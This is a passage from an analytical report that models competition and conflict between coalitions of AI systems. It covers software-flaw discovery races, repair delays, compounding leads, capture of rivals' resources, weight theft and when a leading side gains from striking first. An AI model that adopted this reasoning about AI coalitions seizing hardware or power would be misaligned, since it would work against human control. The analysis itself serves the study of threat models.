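Since k and t enter the formula only as a product, searching for twice as long has the same effect as searching twice as hard. A long fight therefore moves the two sides along the same curve as a larger investment, which is the curve from the software model with diminishing returns. The conjecture holds for flaws, and OD-scaling can happen within one fight even if neither side raises its spending.

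If both sides also get better at searching, they move along the curve faster. Suppose k starts at 0.05 and doubles every 4 months. The total search effort so far then takes the place of kt:

K(t) = 0.05 · (4/ln 2) · (2^(t/4) − 1).

This reaches ln 2 after 7.1 months. The peak is still one quarter because the share depends only on K. The decline after the peak speeds up much more, as the table shows for a program with ten flaws.

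| | k stays at 0.05 | k doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Month of the peak | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| Share only the attacker knows at the peak | 25% | 25% |
| Month when the attacker's chance of having a zero day falls below 10% | 91 | 16 |
| Average time for which only the attacker knows a flaw | 10 months | 2.3 months |

The average in the last row includes flaws that the defender finds first, which count as zero. Equal growth helps the defender in this example because the danger passes in under a year and a half instead of more than seven years. But it also halves the defender's time to prepare for the peak, when an attacker who needs only one zero day has a 94 percent chance of having one.

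Missile defense is a harder case for the conjecture. Suppose the defender of a ship assigns three interceptors to each missile in advance, as in the one-round model. If each interceptor works half the time and a missile that gets through hits the ship 80 percent of the time, the ship takes 0.1 hits on average from one missile, 1 from ten, and 10 from a hundred.

If the defender instead fires one interceptor at a time and checks the result before firing the next, destroying a missile takes two interceptors on average, so a defender with three per missile will rarely run out in a large exchange. Scaling then becomes defensive instead of offensive, because the expected number of hits falls from 0.1 with one missile to about 0.03 with ten and practically zero with a hundred.

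The reversal happens only if the defender has more than two interceptors per missile and time to see the result of one shot before firing the next. With one interceptor per missile, the extra rounds make no difference. The example shows that rounds can matter a good deal when they let one side see what has happened and adapt. In the software example, they only gave both sides more time to search.

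### Head starts

Suppose the attacker begins searching h months before the defender. If t counts from the defender's first day, the share of flaws that only the attacker knows is

(1 − e^(−k(t + h))) · e^(−kt).

If u stands for e^(−kt), the share becomes u − e^(−kh)·u², which peaks at e^(kh)/4 when u = e^(kh)/2. A three-month head start raises the peak from 25 percent to 29 percent if k is 0.05, and to 46 percent if k is 0.20. The same lead matters more when both sides are more capable because they find more flaws in three months.

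The formula applies as long as kh is below ln 2. If the head start is longer or more productive than that, the attacker's advantage is largest on the day the defender starts looking, when the attacker knows a fraction 1 − e^(−kh) of the flaws. With a three-month head start and k = 0.40, that fraction is 70 percent.

An attacker can also have a head start in development, with both sides beginning their searches on the same day. If each side's search rate doubles every 4 months and the attacker's tools are three months ahead, the attacker always searches 2^(3/4), or 1.68, times as fast. For a constant speed ratio a, the peak share is

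(a/(1 + a)) · (1 + a)^(−1/a),

which here is 35 percent. The starting value of k does not matter in this case, but the pace of growth does. If the rates doubled every 8 months, the same three-month lead would make the attacker only 1.30 times as fast, and the peak would be 30 percent.

A head start for the defender lowers the peak. If the defender begins three months early, the peak falls to 22 percent at k = 0.05 and to 14 percent at k = 0.20.

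The AI developer Anthropic tried to give defenders such a lead in 2026. It let about 50 organizations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong security skills, to search their own software for flaws while withholding the model from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, warned that many companies would soon have equally capable models. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations. How much such a lead helps depends on how many flaws the defenders repair before it ends.

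### Slow repairs and new flaws

The examples so far assumed instant repair. If a flaw instead stays exploitable for τ months after the defender finds it, then at time t the defender has repaired only what it had found by t − τ, and the share of flaws still open is e^(−k(t − τ)). Substituting this into the first formula gives the formula for an attacker's head start, with τ in place of h.

A three-month repair delay therefore does the same harm as a three-month head start for the attacker, and the harm grows as both sides get better at finding flaws. If repairs take τ months, a defender's lead of h months is worth only h − τ, so three months of early access to a better tool only offsets a three-month repair delay.

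The set of flaws also rarely stays the same. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that new features and vendors' updates keep introducing flaws, and even security fixes can. Let ν be the number of new flaws per month. Even if the defender found each flaw the moment it appeared, each repair would take τ months, so about ν·τ flaws would be open at any time. With 20 new flaws a month and two-month repairs, about 40 would be open.

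When discovery takes time, the number is higher. If both sides find each flaw at rate k, the number of flaws that the attacker knows and can still exploit settles at

ν · (τ + e^(−kτ)/(2k)).

The second term shrinks toward zero as k rises, but the first does not depend on k. The table gives the result for 20 new flaws a month.

| Search rate k (per month) | Repairs take two months | Repairs take half a month |
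|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 221 | 205 |
| 0.2 | 74 | 55 |
| 1 | 41 | 16 |
| 5 | 40 | 10 |

As both sides get faster at finding flaws, repair becomes the defender's main constraint. When both search quickly, repairing four times as fast removes three quarters of the exploitable flaws. The same improvement hardly helps when both search slowly, because the defender has not found most of those flaws.

If the rates of new flaws, searching and repair all rise by the same factor, the number of exploitable flaws stays the same. A coalition that writes code twice as fast and searches it twice as fast, but repairs it no faster, ends up with nearly twice as many exploitable flaws at high k. It could avoid this by checking code before putting it into use, which lowers ν. If such a check caught 90 percent of new flaws, the minimum number of exploitable flaws with two-month repairs would fall from 40 to 4.

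### When a defender can cover everything

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives conditions under which repeated testing and repair eventually close every gap. It covers attacks on AI systems, where each point of the attack surface is a prompt or conversation that makes the system misbehave, but the same mathematics applies to software flaws.

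They assume that every open gap has at least a probability ε of discovery in each round, that the defender repairs whatever it finds by the next round, and that no later change undoes a repair. A given gap then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of N gaps survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most

N(1 − ε)^t.

The bound goes to zero as t grows, so a finite attack surface is eventually covered with certainty. If ε is 5 percent, the bound falls below 10 percent after 90 rounds for 10 gaps and after 180 rounds for 1,000, so covering a hundred times as many gaps takes only twice as long.

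That comparison makes the defender's position look better than it is, because a larger surface usually makes each gap harder to find. If each round tests one of N points at random, and all of them are initially open, ε is 1/N. By Majumdar and Chavan's formula, the average time to finish is then N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) rounds, which is about 29 for 10 points and 519 for 100. If the 100 points fall into ten equal families of related gaps and one repair closes a whole family, the average returns to 29 rounds.

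The last gaps may also be harder to find than the first. The defender still finds a given gap eventually if its chances of finding it in successive rounds, however small, add up to infinity. A chance of 1/t in round t is enough, but if the chance is 1/t² from the second round on, the gap has a 50% chance of never being found.

The guarantee is much weaker when the attack surface keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan use the example of an AI system's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, because a longer window allows attacks that would not fit in a shorter one. The defender can still cover each attack eventually, but some other attack may be open at every moment. Suppose that by round t the defender has covered attacks 1 to t of an endless list. Attack 50 is covered from round 50 onward, but attack t + 1 is still open at every round t. Defensive saturation can therefore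 fail against an attacker who needs only one gap, even though the defender never stops improving.

The assumptions about repair are also hard to meet. A defender may find a failure and have no effective fix for it, and later training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Fixes that sometimes fail are less of a problem than fixes that don't last, because if each attempt works with some minimum probability and failed attempts do no harm, the defender still finishes but takes longer.

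The other half of the paper asks how much a defender should spend on finding flaws and how much on fast repair. An attacker and a defender race to find a single flaw, at rates a and d. The attacker wins with probability a/(a + d), which is the ratio form with a decisiveness parameter of 1. If it wins, the defender ends the intrusion at rate μ, so the expected time under intrusion is

(1/μ) · a/(a + d).

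The attacker chooses its effort after seeing the defender's investment. It gives up when d·μ, the speed of discovery times the speed of repair, reaches a threshold. This threshold is higher when an intrusion is worth more and lower when searching costs more. Doubling the speed of repair therefore deters the attacker as much as doubling the speed of discovery.

Faster repair can also be worthwhile even when it deters nobody. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of intrusion was 58 percent whether the defender could invest only in discovery or in repair as well. But being able to invest in repair cut the expected time under intrusion from 0.58 units to 0.25. As in the examples above, the parameters are illustrative.

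### What AI systems have found, and what people have fixed

The US defense research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 (DARPA 2024). A year later, the finalists' systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems found 86 percent of the planted flaws, up from 37 percent, and patched 80 percent of those they found, up from 68 percent. Producing a patch took 45 minutes on average.

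The contest was easier than ordinary security work in some respects. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that seven systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. The organizers wrote most of the flaws, modeling them on past ones. They put 30 of the 63 inside a marked code change of at most about 1,400 lines, which narrowed where the systems had to look. Patches also earned more points than proofs that a flaw existed, whereas outside the contest there may be nobody paying for repairs.

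The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java code but none of the six in C. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 45-minute average may not apply to every kind of software.

Checking code before release can catch at least some flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* mentions that Google's Big Sleep project used AI to find a bug in the database engine SQLite that human reviewers had missed. Developers fixed it before the affected version came out, so it never added to the flaws in use. A single case doesn't show what share of new flaws such checks would catch.

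The largest public counts come from Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other Claude models have found. The table shows the counts on November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
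| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they reviewed, so false alarms do not explain why so few of those were patched. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without that review, in some cases at the maintainers' request, and says these reports may include false positives. As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had patched 12 percent of everything reported.

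In May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws. Anthropic gave three reasons the count was low: many reports were recent, some patches appear without public notice, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, leaving out the slowest. The November share includes flaws of every severity, many reported recently, so comparing it with the May figure cannot show whether repair has become faster.

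Repair has gone much faster where organizations fix their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's security product, using a different model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference in speed to businesses repairing their own software, while open-source projects mostly rely on volunteers. Two coalitions of AI systems would presumably resemble the businesses, since each could use its own systems to repair its own code. They would still need to test the repairs and install them on every copy.

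The security expert Bruce Schneier was skeptical of the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and he objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. The dashboard now partly addresses this objection by publishing details of a flaw once the disclosure period ends. It also lists a cryptographic fingerprint for each of 7,349 findings, so outsiders can later check the details against what Anthropic committed to. It is still unclear why so few flaws were patched. Maintainers may lack time, or they may think many of the flaws matter too little to fix. The dashboard counts a flaw as confirmed even if the maintainer is unlikely to repair it, for example because attackers could rarely reach that part of the code.

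There is much less evidence about attackers, and no comparable public count of the flaws they have found. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says, based on security analyses by AI companies, that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in real operations. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. That result shows what a capable model can do in a test, but not how often attackers find flaws before defenders do.

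So nobody can say with much confidence where software now lies on the curve. The Firefox result is weak evidence that it is still on the rising part, where growth on both sides helps the attacker. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had two versions earlier with a weaker model. If earlier searches had already found most of the flaws, a better tool should have found few more.

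### Organizations that patch slowly

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that organizations with weak security will fall further behind. AI should let attackers exploit new flaws sooner, so patching as fast as today's best defenders will not be enough. The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Businesses with weak security tend to raise their security spending after a successful attack, which would be late if attacks became much more frequent.

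Some sectors patch far more slowly than that. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes Jennifer Roberts, an official at the US health research agency ARPA-H, as saying that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days elsewhere. If ten new flaws a month affect an organization, ν·τ is about 160 in health care and 20 to 30 elsewhere.

Producing patches in 45 minutes would remove only part of this delay. Cybersecurity Dive reports that critical infrastructure operators often run customized equipment on which patches are hard to test and may be impossible to install. By March 2026, the DARPA finalists had found 83 more flaws in over 30 software projects, but they had trouble persuading infrastructure operators to use their tools. Theori, which came third in the contest, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Some operators were interested but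 could not get permission.

When software developers get better at finding flaws, organizations that are slow to install patches can end up worse off. By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first. An organization that takes 90 days to install a patch is then exposed for about 45 days to a flaw that anyone can read about. With ten such patches a month, it has about 15 publicly known flaws open at any time. If AI raises the number of patches to 50 a month and the organization gets no faster, it has about 75 open flaws. Attackers would not have found all of these on their own, so the organization's exposure can rise even if attackers' search tools do not improve.

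Slow organizations do get some of the benefit. Equipment makers build open-source software into their products, so repairs to that software can eventually reach operators who never dealt with the people who found the flaws. The repairs help only once somebody installs them. In the meantime, Anthropic recommends protections that do not depend on any single patch, such as safer default settings, detailed logs and two-factor authentication. Only 40 percent of businesses in the UK survey used two-factor authentication.

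## When an early lead pays for a larger one

Organizations that patch slowly fall behind because attackers improve and they do not. A side can also lose ground while it is improving, if its rival's lead makes further gains easier. One way this happens is reinvestment, in which a coalition uses the capability it has to build more, for example by having its AI systems write better AI software. Another is capture, in which a coalition takes resources from its opponent and fights the next round with them. Reinvestment can widen a lead in peacetime, but capture needs a fight. (The numbers in the worked examples are again invented, except where they come from a named paper.)

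### Capability that speeds its own growth

A simple equation for reinvestment is

dx/dt = c·x^φ,

where x is a coalition's capability, c sets the general pace, and φ is the reinvestment exponent. At φ = 1, capability grows by the same percentage in every period. Below 1, the percentage falls as capability rises, and above 1 it increases. Suppose two coalitions follow this law with c = 1, and one starts with 1.2 units against the other's 1.

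| φ | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 37.2 | 36 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 10 | 26,432 | 22,026 | 1.20 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 37.7 | 16 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | about 6,000 | 100 | 60 |

At φ = 0.5, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's shrinks almost to one, although the gap between them grows from 0.2 units to 1.2. The leader's chance of winning therefore falls under the ratio form of the contest success function and rises under the difference form. At φ = 1.5, most of the change comes at the end. Under the ratio form with m = 1, the leader's chance rises from 0.55 to 0.70 in the first 1.5 units of time and to 0.98 in the next 0.3.

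The last row is somewhat doubtful. At φ = 1.5, the leader's capability becomes infinite in the formula at time 1.83, and the follower's at time 2. Chips, power or useful ideas would run out before then, and the 60-to-1 ratio appears only if the law still holds when the leader is 5,000 times as capable as it was at the start.

The leader's head start stays the same length as both coalitions reinvest. Both follow the same law, so the follower reaches each level of capability that the leader did, at the same speed and after the same delay. In the example, the delay is 0.19 units of time at φ = 0.5, 0.18 at φ = 1 and 0.17 at φ = 1.5. If a unit of time is a year, the follower is always about two months behind. φ affects how large an advantage in capability this delay gives the leader. A follower that survives the two months will have the leader's current capability, but during them it may face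 an opponent many times stronger.

For AI research, φ depends on two opposing effects. Suppose the effort that AI systems put into research rises with their capability as x^α, while the effort needed for each further percentage gain rises as x^β because the easy improvements come first. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to x^(α − β), which gives

φ = 1 + α − β.

A lead widens by itself only if α exceeds β, meaning that better systems add to research faster than research gets harder. If α is 1, φ is 1.5 when β is 0.5 and 0.5 when β is 1.5. Disagreements about whether AI research could keep accelerating on its own are often about the values of α and β.

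Partial automation keeps α low. If AI systems did half of the work in a research project instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, because people would still do the other half at the old pace. Further improvement in the systems would then hardly speed up research. By this reasoning, α is close to zero and φ falls below 1 until the systems can take over more of the remaining work. Experiments that need a fixed amount of computing time would limit the speedup in the same way. The share of research that AI systems perform is therefore a poor measure of how much faster the research goes.

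Steady exponential progress is not good evidence that φ is 1 either. AI developers have been adding staff and hardware from outside the loop, which raises c. If c grows exponentially and φ is 0.5, capability eventually grows exponentially too, at twice the rate of c. An observer who saw only the smooth curve might conclude that leads persist, even though an inherited lead would be shrinking. Estimating φ would require separating the growth due to outside investment from the growth due to better systems.

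Under diminishing returns, a coalition that started late can close the relative gap, but not if it keeps investing less than its rival. If φ is 0.5 and one coalition's c is always twice the other's, the ratio of their capabilities settles at 4 to 1, whatever it was at the start.

### Winnings carried into the next round

A coalition can extend its lead by capturing resources, without doing any research. Suppose two coalitions commit all their resources in each round, the contest success function divides the total between them, and each fights the next round with its share. If the ratio of their resources is x before a round, it is x^m afterward. The table shows the leader's share of the total, starting from 60 units against 40.

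| m | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 71% | 80% |
| 2 | 69% | 84% | 96% |

After n rounds, the original ratio is raised to the power m^n, which shrinks toward zero if m is below 1 and grows without limit if m is above 1. Whether m is above or below 1 matters more than its exact value. At m = 0.9 any lead eventually disappears, and at m = 1.1 a side with any lead eventually takes everything, though both take many rounds.

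In the table, all resources are at stake in every round and are divided without any luck. If a coalition instead had a 60 percent chance of taking everything, the conflict would end in the first round and the lead would have no time to grow. Smaller stakes slow the process without moving the boundary. At m = 2, if each round redistributes only a tenth of the resources, the leader has 63 percent after three rounds instead of 96, and needs about 34 rounds to reach 96. A defender that can protect most of its resources gains time to change something else, such as its rate of growth.

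When fighting strength is compute raised to a power a, the ratio of compute after a round is x^(a·m), so the boundary is at a·m = 1. We can estimate that product from data on compute and victories, so the condition is easier to check than it might seem.

Hwang's estimates from battle records fall on both sides of the boundary, at 0.70 for seventeenth-century Europe and 3.42 for the Second World War. At 0.70, a side with 60 units against 40 loses part of its lead if the winner takes the spoils after every battle. If the winner takes them only after a best-of-11 series, the effective exponent is about 1.9 and the lead grows. Whether winnings compound can therefore depend on how often they are turned into new strength.

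### When a standoff can last

Hirshleifer studied the same boundary in his work on anarchy, which he defined as a situation where participants seize and defend resources with no authority above them. His examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners fighting off claim jumpers and male elephant seals fighting over females. He found that anarchy can be orderly and last a long time if decisiveness is low enough.

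The capture equation suggests how low. Suppose the coalitions are fighting over the resource base itself, and each splits what it holds between fighting and producing. If the leader devotes r times as large a share to fighting as its opponent does, the ratio of resources after a round is (r·x)^m. When m is below 1, the ratio stops changing at

x = r^(m/(1 − m)).

If one side devotes a 10 percent larger share to fighting, it ends up with 1.1 times its opponent's resources at m = 0.5, 2.4 times at m = 0.9, and 6.1 times at m = 0.95. The exponent goes to infinity as m approaches 1. When m is 1 or higher, no stable division exists, and a slight difference in effort is enough to give one side everything. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, likewise places the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model at decisiveness values above one.

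Hirshleifer's other condition, that each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive, can fail well before m reaches 1. Suppose each side chooses the share f that gives it the most income once the division has settled. Its income is its part of the resource base times the share 1 − f that it leaves for production. Writing n for m/(1 − m), the gain from a little more fighting balances the loss of production when

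n·p₂/f₁ = 1/(1 − f₁).

For two equal sides, p₂ is one half, so f = n/(n + 2), which simplifies to m/(2 − m). With 100 units in total, each side puts a third of its resources into fighting at m = 0.5 and earns 33 units. At m = 0.9, each side puts in 82 percent and earns 9 units. If a coalition needs 15 units to keep running, the standoff fails above m = 0.82.

In the one-round model behind the paradox of power, the same minimum of 15 units failed only above m = 2.3. The results differ because the two sides in the one-round model fight over only the output. If their shares of the output became the next round's resources, the coalitions with 60 and 40 units would be equal after one round at any m up to 4, and would stay equal. A lead compounds through capture only if the larger side turns its extra resources into extra force. It is likely to do so when the two sides fight over the machines themselves,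 and less likely when they fight over what the machines produce.

Hausken reached the opposite conclusion from Hirshleifer by treating each side as a group with a collective action problem, in which every member benefits from the group's fighting but would prefer that others did it. In that model, fighting and production can continue together even when decisiveness is well above one and each member needs a high income. This balance becomes gradually easier to upset as decisiveness rises. It is also easier to upset when fighting is more costly, when the groups differ in fighting efficiency, or when they are equal in size.

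How unified an AI coalition is partly determines which model fits it better. A coalition of rival companies and governments would probably resemble Hausken's groups. Copies of one system that all pursue the same goal would have little reason to leave the fighting to one another, so they would resemble Hirshleifer's single actors. A conflict between two such unified coalitions would therefore be less stable than human experience suggests, although nobody has observed one.

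Anarchy can break down into a hierarchy, which is where capture at high m leads. It can also break down into what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, where nobody tries to hold resources because they are too hard to keep. Fish in the open sea, for example, eat what they find and do not defend territory. Software that moved constantly between poorly guarded machines might behave similarly, which would make it hard for either coalition to build a lead through capture.

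### Rivals that spur each other on, and rivals that give up

So far, leads have grown or shrunk while each side's effort stayed the same. But if winning today's fight makes tomorrow's easier, both sides have more reason to fight hard today. Suppose two equal coalitions compete for 100 units in each of two rounds at m = 1, and fighting uses up resources. If the first round's result doesn't affect the second, each side's best choice is to spend 25 units in each round.

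If the winner of the opening round becomes twice as effective in the next one, it wins that next round with probability 2/3, and each side spends 100 · (2/3) · (1/3), or about 22 units. After subtracting this spending, the stronger side expects to gain 44 units and the weaker side 11. Winning the opening round is therefore worth an extra 33 units, so each side spends 33 on it instead of 25. In the next round, each side spends less than the 25 units it would spend if the two were equally effective, because the lead makes the contest less even.

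Economists call one of these reactions the Red Queen effect, in which closely matched opponents push each other to invest but neither gets ahead. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place. The other reaction is the discouragement effect, in which a wide gap reduces both sides' effort because the leader is already safe and the follower has little hope of catching up.

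*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) uses these effects to explain when power in a society ends up equally divided and when it ends up with one ruler or a few. Each player holds a stock of power, which decays unless the player invests in maintaining it. Power raises the chance of winning a prize according to the difference form, and faster accumulation has a higher cost per unit. The paper extends Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of a contest between a country's elites and the rest of its society, in which a side below a certain level of power faces an extra cost for each unit it adds.

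With two sides, the benefit of one more unit of power is

k·p₁·p₂.

The marginal benefit is the same for both sides, because any gain in one side's chance of winning is an equal loss in the other's. At k = 4, the benefit is 1 when the sides are equal, 0.42 when the gap is half a unit, and 0.07 when the gap is one unit. The benefit is proportional to the product of the two sides' chances of winning, which is largest when the sides are equal, producing the Red Queen effect, and shrinks toward zero as the gap widens, producing the discouragement effect.

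Papazyan gives exact conditions for each outcome. Full parity, with both sides at the maximum level of power, is stable if the benefit at equality (here k/4) exceeds the cost of maintaining the last unit. Dominance is stable if it is worthwhile for the leader to maintain its power but not for a rival with none to start building it. Since the benefit is the same for both, a lead between just two sides can become permanent only if the leader's cost of power is lower than its rival's.

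One of Papazyan's simulations sets k at 4, the maximum level of power at 1, and the rate of decay at 0.1, and makes power more expensive for any side with less than half a unit. With only two sides, parity is stable under these values because the benefit of 1 exceeds the maintenance cost of 0.3. Dominance is also stable, so the outcome depends on where the two sides start. If they start with 0.6 and 0.4 units, both keep investing until each has 1 unit. If they start with 0.6 and 0.1, the weaker side stops investing and its power decays to zero, while the leader settles at about 0.6 units and wins 92 percent of the time.

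The dominant side in this example ends up with less power than either side has at parity. Acemoglu and Robinson found the same result in their model, and concluded that the strongest states develop through continued competition with a strong society. If the same held for two coalitions of AI systems, an observer could not infer safety from slow growth, because a leader may stop building once nobody is left to challenge it.

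Papazyan shows that when there are three or more sides, a leader can extend its lead without a cost advantage. If one side has a full unit of power and two others have none, the leader benefits about twice as much from additional power as either rival does at k = 4. Parity also becomes harder to maintain as the number of sides grows, because each side faces more combined opposition. N equal sides can maintain parity only if k·(N − 1)/N² exceeds the maintenance cost, which with the values above is true for up to 12 sides. A conflict among many AI developers could therefore concentrate power even if none of them had cheaper access to it.

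The result also depends on how far ahead the players look. Papazyan's players each live for one period and then pass their power on. If they were patient enough, full parity would be the only stable outcome, because a follower would accept being worse off while catching up in return for a permanent benefit. AI coalitions might be very patient, which would weaken the discouragement effect, but they might also expect the conflict to end soon, which would strengthen it. Papazyan expects unequal outcomes to be more likely if winners gain power from their victories, as under capture.

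Discouragement works somewhat differently under the ratio form, where the benefit of one more unit to a side with strength x is m·p₁·p₂/x. The weaker side has the smaller x, so it gains more from an extra unit than the leader does, 1.5 times as much at 60 against 40. Whether a very weak side gives up depends again on whether m is above 1. Against 60 units, the first unit of effort adds about 1.6 percentage points to the weaker side's chance at m = 1, but only about 0.03 at m = 2. A side far behind in a decisive contest must make a large effort before its chances improve much, and it may decide not to try.

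All of this assumes that saved effort has some other use. A political group that gives up on a contest can spend its money on something else. A coalition that expects its opponent to destroy it has little reason to save anything, so it may keep fighting when it is far enough behind that a political group would give up. A coalition seems more likely to give up if it expects to keep running on a smaller share of the hardware after losing.

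### Imitation, theft and scarce inputs

A follower can also catch up by copying. *The Power Game* (2026), a theoretical paper on competition between two AI laboratories, describes the gap g between them with the equation

g′ = (1 − μ)·g + x₁ − x₂.

Here g′ is the gap in the next period, x₁ and x₂ are the two laboratories' investments in training, and μ is the fraction of the gap that disappears through imitation each period. The paper measures capability on a scale where a given gap always means the same ratio between the values of the two systems' work.

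If the leader's investment advantage stays constant, the gap rises toward (x₁ − x₂)/μ, the point at which imitation narrows it as fast as the extra investment widens it. With an advantage of 5 units a period and μ at 0.1, the gap reaches about 33 units after ten periods and never exceeds 50. If μ is 0.25, the limit is 20. If the leader loses its investment advantage, imitation halves the gap in about 6.6 periods at μ = 0.1 and in 2.4 at μ = 0.25.

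The limit disappears if the leader can invest more because it is ahead. Suppose the leader invests more than its rival by a fraction s of the current gap. The gap is then multiplied by 1 + s − μ each period, so it widens whenever s exceeds μ, the fraction of the gap that the rival closes by copying.

Under the reinvestment law, a small lead widens at the percentage rate c·(φ − 1)·x^(φ − 1), where x is how capable the two sides already are. At φ = 1.5 and c = 1, this is 0.5·√x. If imitation closes the lead at a rate of 1 per unit of time, the lead shrinks until both sides have about 4 units of capability and widens after that. So imitation that has kept two rivals close for years might no longer be enough to do so as they improve. At φ = 1 or below, any amount of imitation shrinks an inherited lead, however capable the two sides become.

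Theft is a more abrupt form of copying. The capability of an AI system is mostly in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and a rival that steals them gets the whole system at once. Suppose the leader adds 5 units to its gap every month, and the follower has a 5 percent chance each month of stealing the weights and closing the gap completely. The long-run average gap is 100 units, the same as if the follower closed 5 percent of the gap every month through imitation. But with theft the gap is sometimes close to zero and sometimes well above 100, so a coalition that measured its lead a month ago might not know whether it still had one.

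The leader has some control over how much a rival can copy. *The Power Game* considers a laboratory that sells access to its best system, which lets the buyer learn from it. If the seller's system is 1.1 times as valuable as the buyer's own, the seller can earn a margin of only 9 percent, but if it is twice as valuable, the margin is 50 percent. When the two are close, the small profit may not make up for helping a rival, so the seller refuses to sell. With a large enough lead, it may start selling again. Imitation through purchased access may therefore be slowest when the race is closest, although staff who change jobs and published research would still spread ideas.

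Scarce hardware also limits reinvestment. In *The Power Game*, training competes with household services for chips, and the price of compute rises as training takes more of it. Suppose there are 100 units of compute, households spend a fixed amount on services, and the price per unit is 1 when nobody trains. The price rises to 2 when training takes 50 units and to 10 when it takes 90. Training on 90 units therefore costs nine times as much as training on 50, and the extra money goes to whoever owns the chips. A leader cannot buy more compute than exists, but its profits may let it outbid a poorer rival.

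The same model gives no reason to expect the race to stop at equality. If neither laboratory trains, either one can gain by training a little, because the benefit is proportional to the amount of training while the cost rises with its square, so the benefit is larger when the amount is small enough. This is the simplest form of the Red Queen effect. The paper does not estimate any of its parameters from data, so it cannot show how strong the incentive is or how large μ is for real laboratories.

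### From commercial leads to leads in a fight

Anthropic, a leading developer, warned that many companies would soon match Claude Mythos Preview, so it expected its lead to be short. The warning was a forecast from a company with an interest in making defenders hurry. But if it was right, companies were closing gaps quickly in ordinary commercial competition, through imitation or independent progress.

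Gaps may close more slowly in an open conflict, because much of what lets a follower catch up depends on peace. Commercial rivals buy chips from the same suppliers, hire one another's researchers, read the same papers and test one another's products. A coalition at war would try to stop all of this. If μ fell from 0.1 to 0.02, a constant investment advantage of 5 units would sustain a gap of 250 units instead of 50. Gaps could also close faster, because a side that no longer feared lawsuits or sanctions would have less to deter it from stealing.

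Peaceful competition also does not involve capture. A company that loses customers may lose revenue, but its rival does not seize its data centers and use them against it. Commercial leads could therefore stay small for years even if m in a fight between the same parties were well above 1. A commercial lead could also overstate a company's advantage in a fight, since the company might dominate a market because customers dislike switching, which would not help its systems fight.

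Public releases may also be a poor guide to who is ahead. A developer can use a model internally before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so the gap between released models can be smaller or larger than the gap between the systems that would take part in a conflict. Releases also depend on prices, safety checks and marketing. Frequent changes in which developer leads among released models are therefore fairly weak evidence that no developer could keep a lead if it stopped releasing its models.

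Even a correct estimate of how far a follower lags the leader would not be enough to predict how it would fare in a fight. A follower that is always two months behind looks competitive over several years of trade, because it eventually offers everything the leader did, but in a fight it may be defeated within those two months.

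## Whether to strike early or keep growing

A leader that could defeat its follower within two months has to decide whether to attack. In the stationary model, the timing of an attack doesn't matter, because a side's chance of winning is the same next month as today. When the two sides grow at different rates, each has better and worse times to fight.

As in the earlier example, the smaller side starts with 30 units and doubles them every 4 months, while the larger side starts with 70 and doubles them every 6. These numbers are invented. The table gives the larger side's chance of winning under the ratio form, depending on when they fight.

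| Month of the fight | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 14.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

At a decisiveness of m = 2, the larger side loses about 34 percentage points if it waits until its rival has caught up, so it has a reason to strike first. The smaller side has a reason to delay for the same reason. The larger side's loss from waiting rises with decisiveness, from 20 points at m = 1 to 49 at m = 5.

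### A deal that would not last

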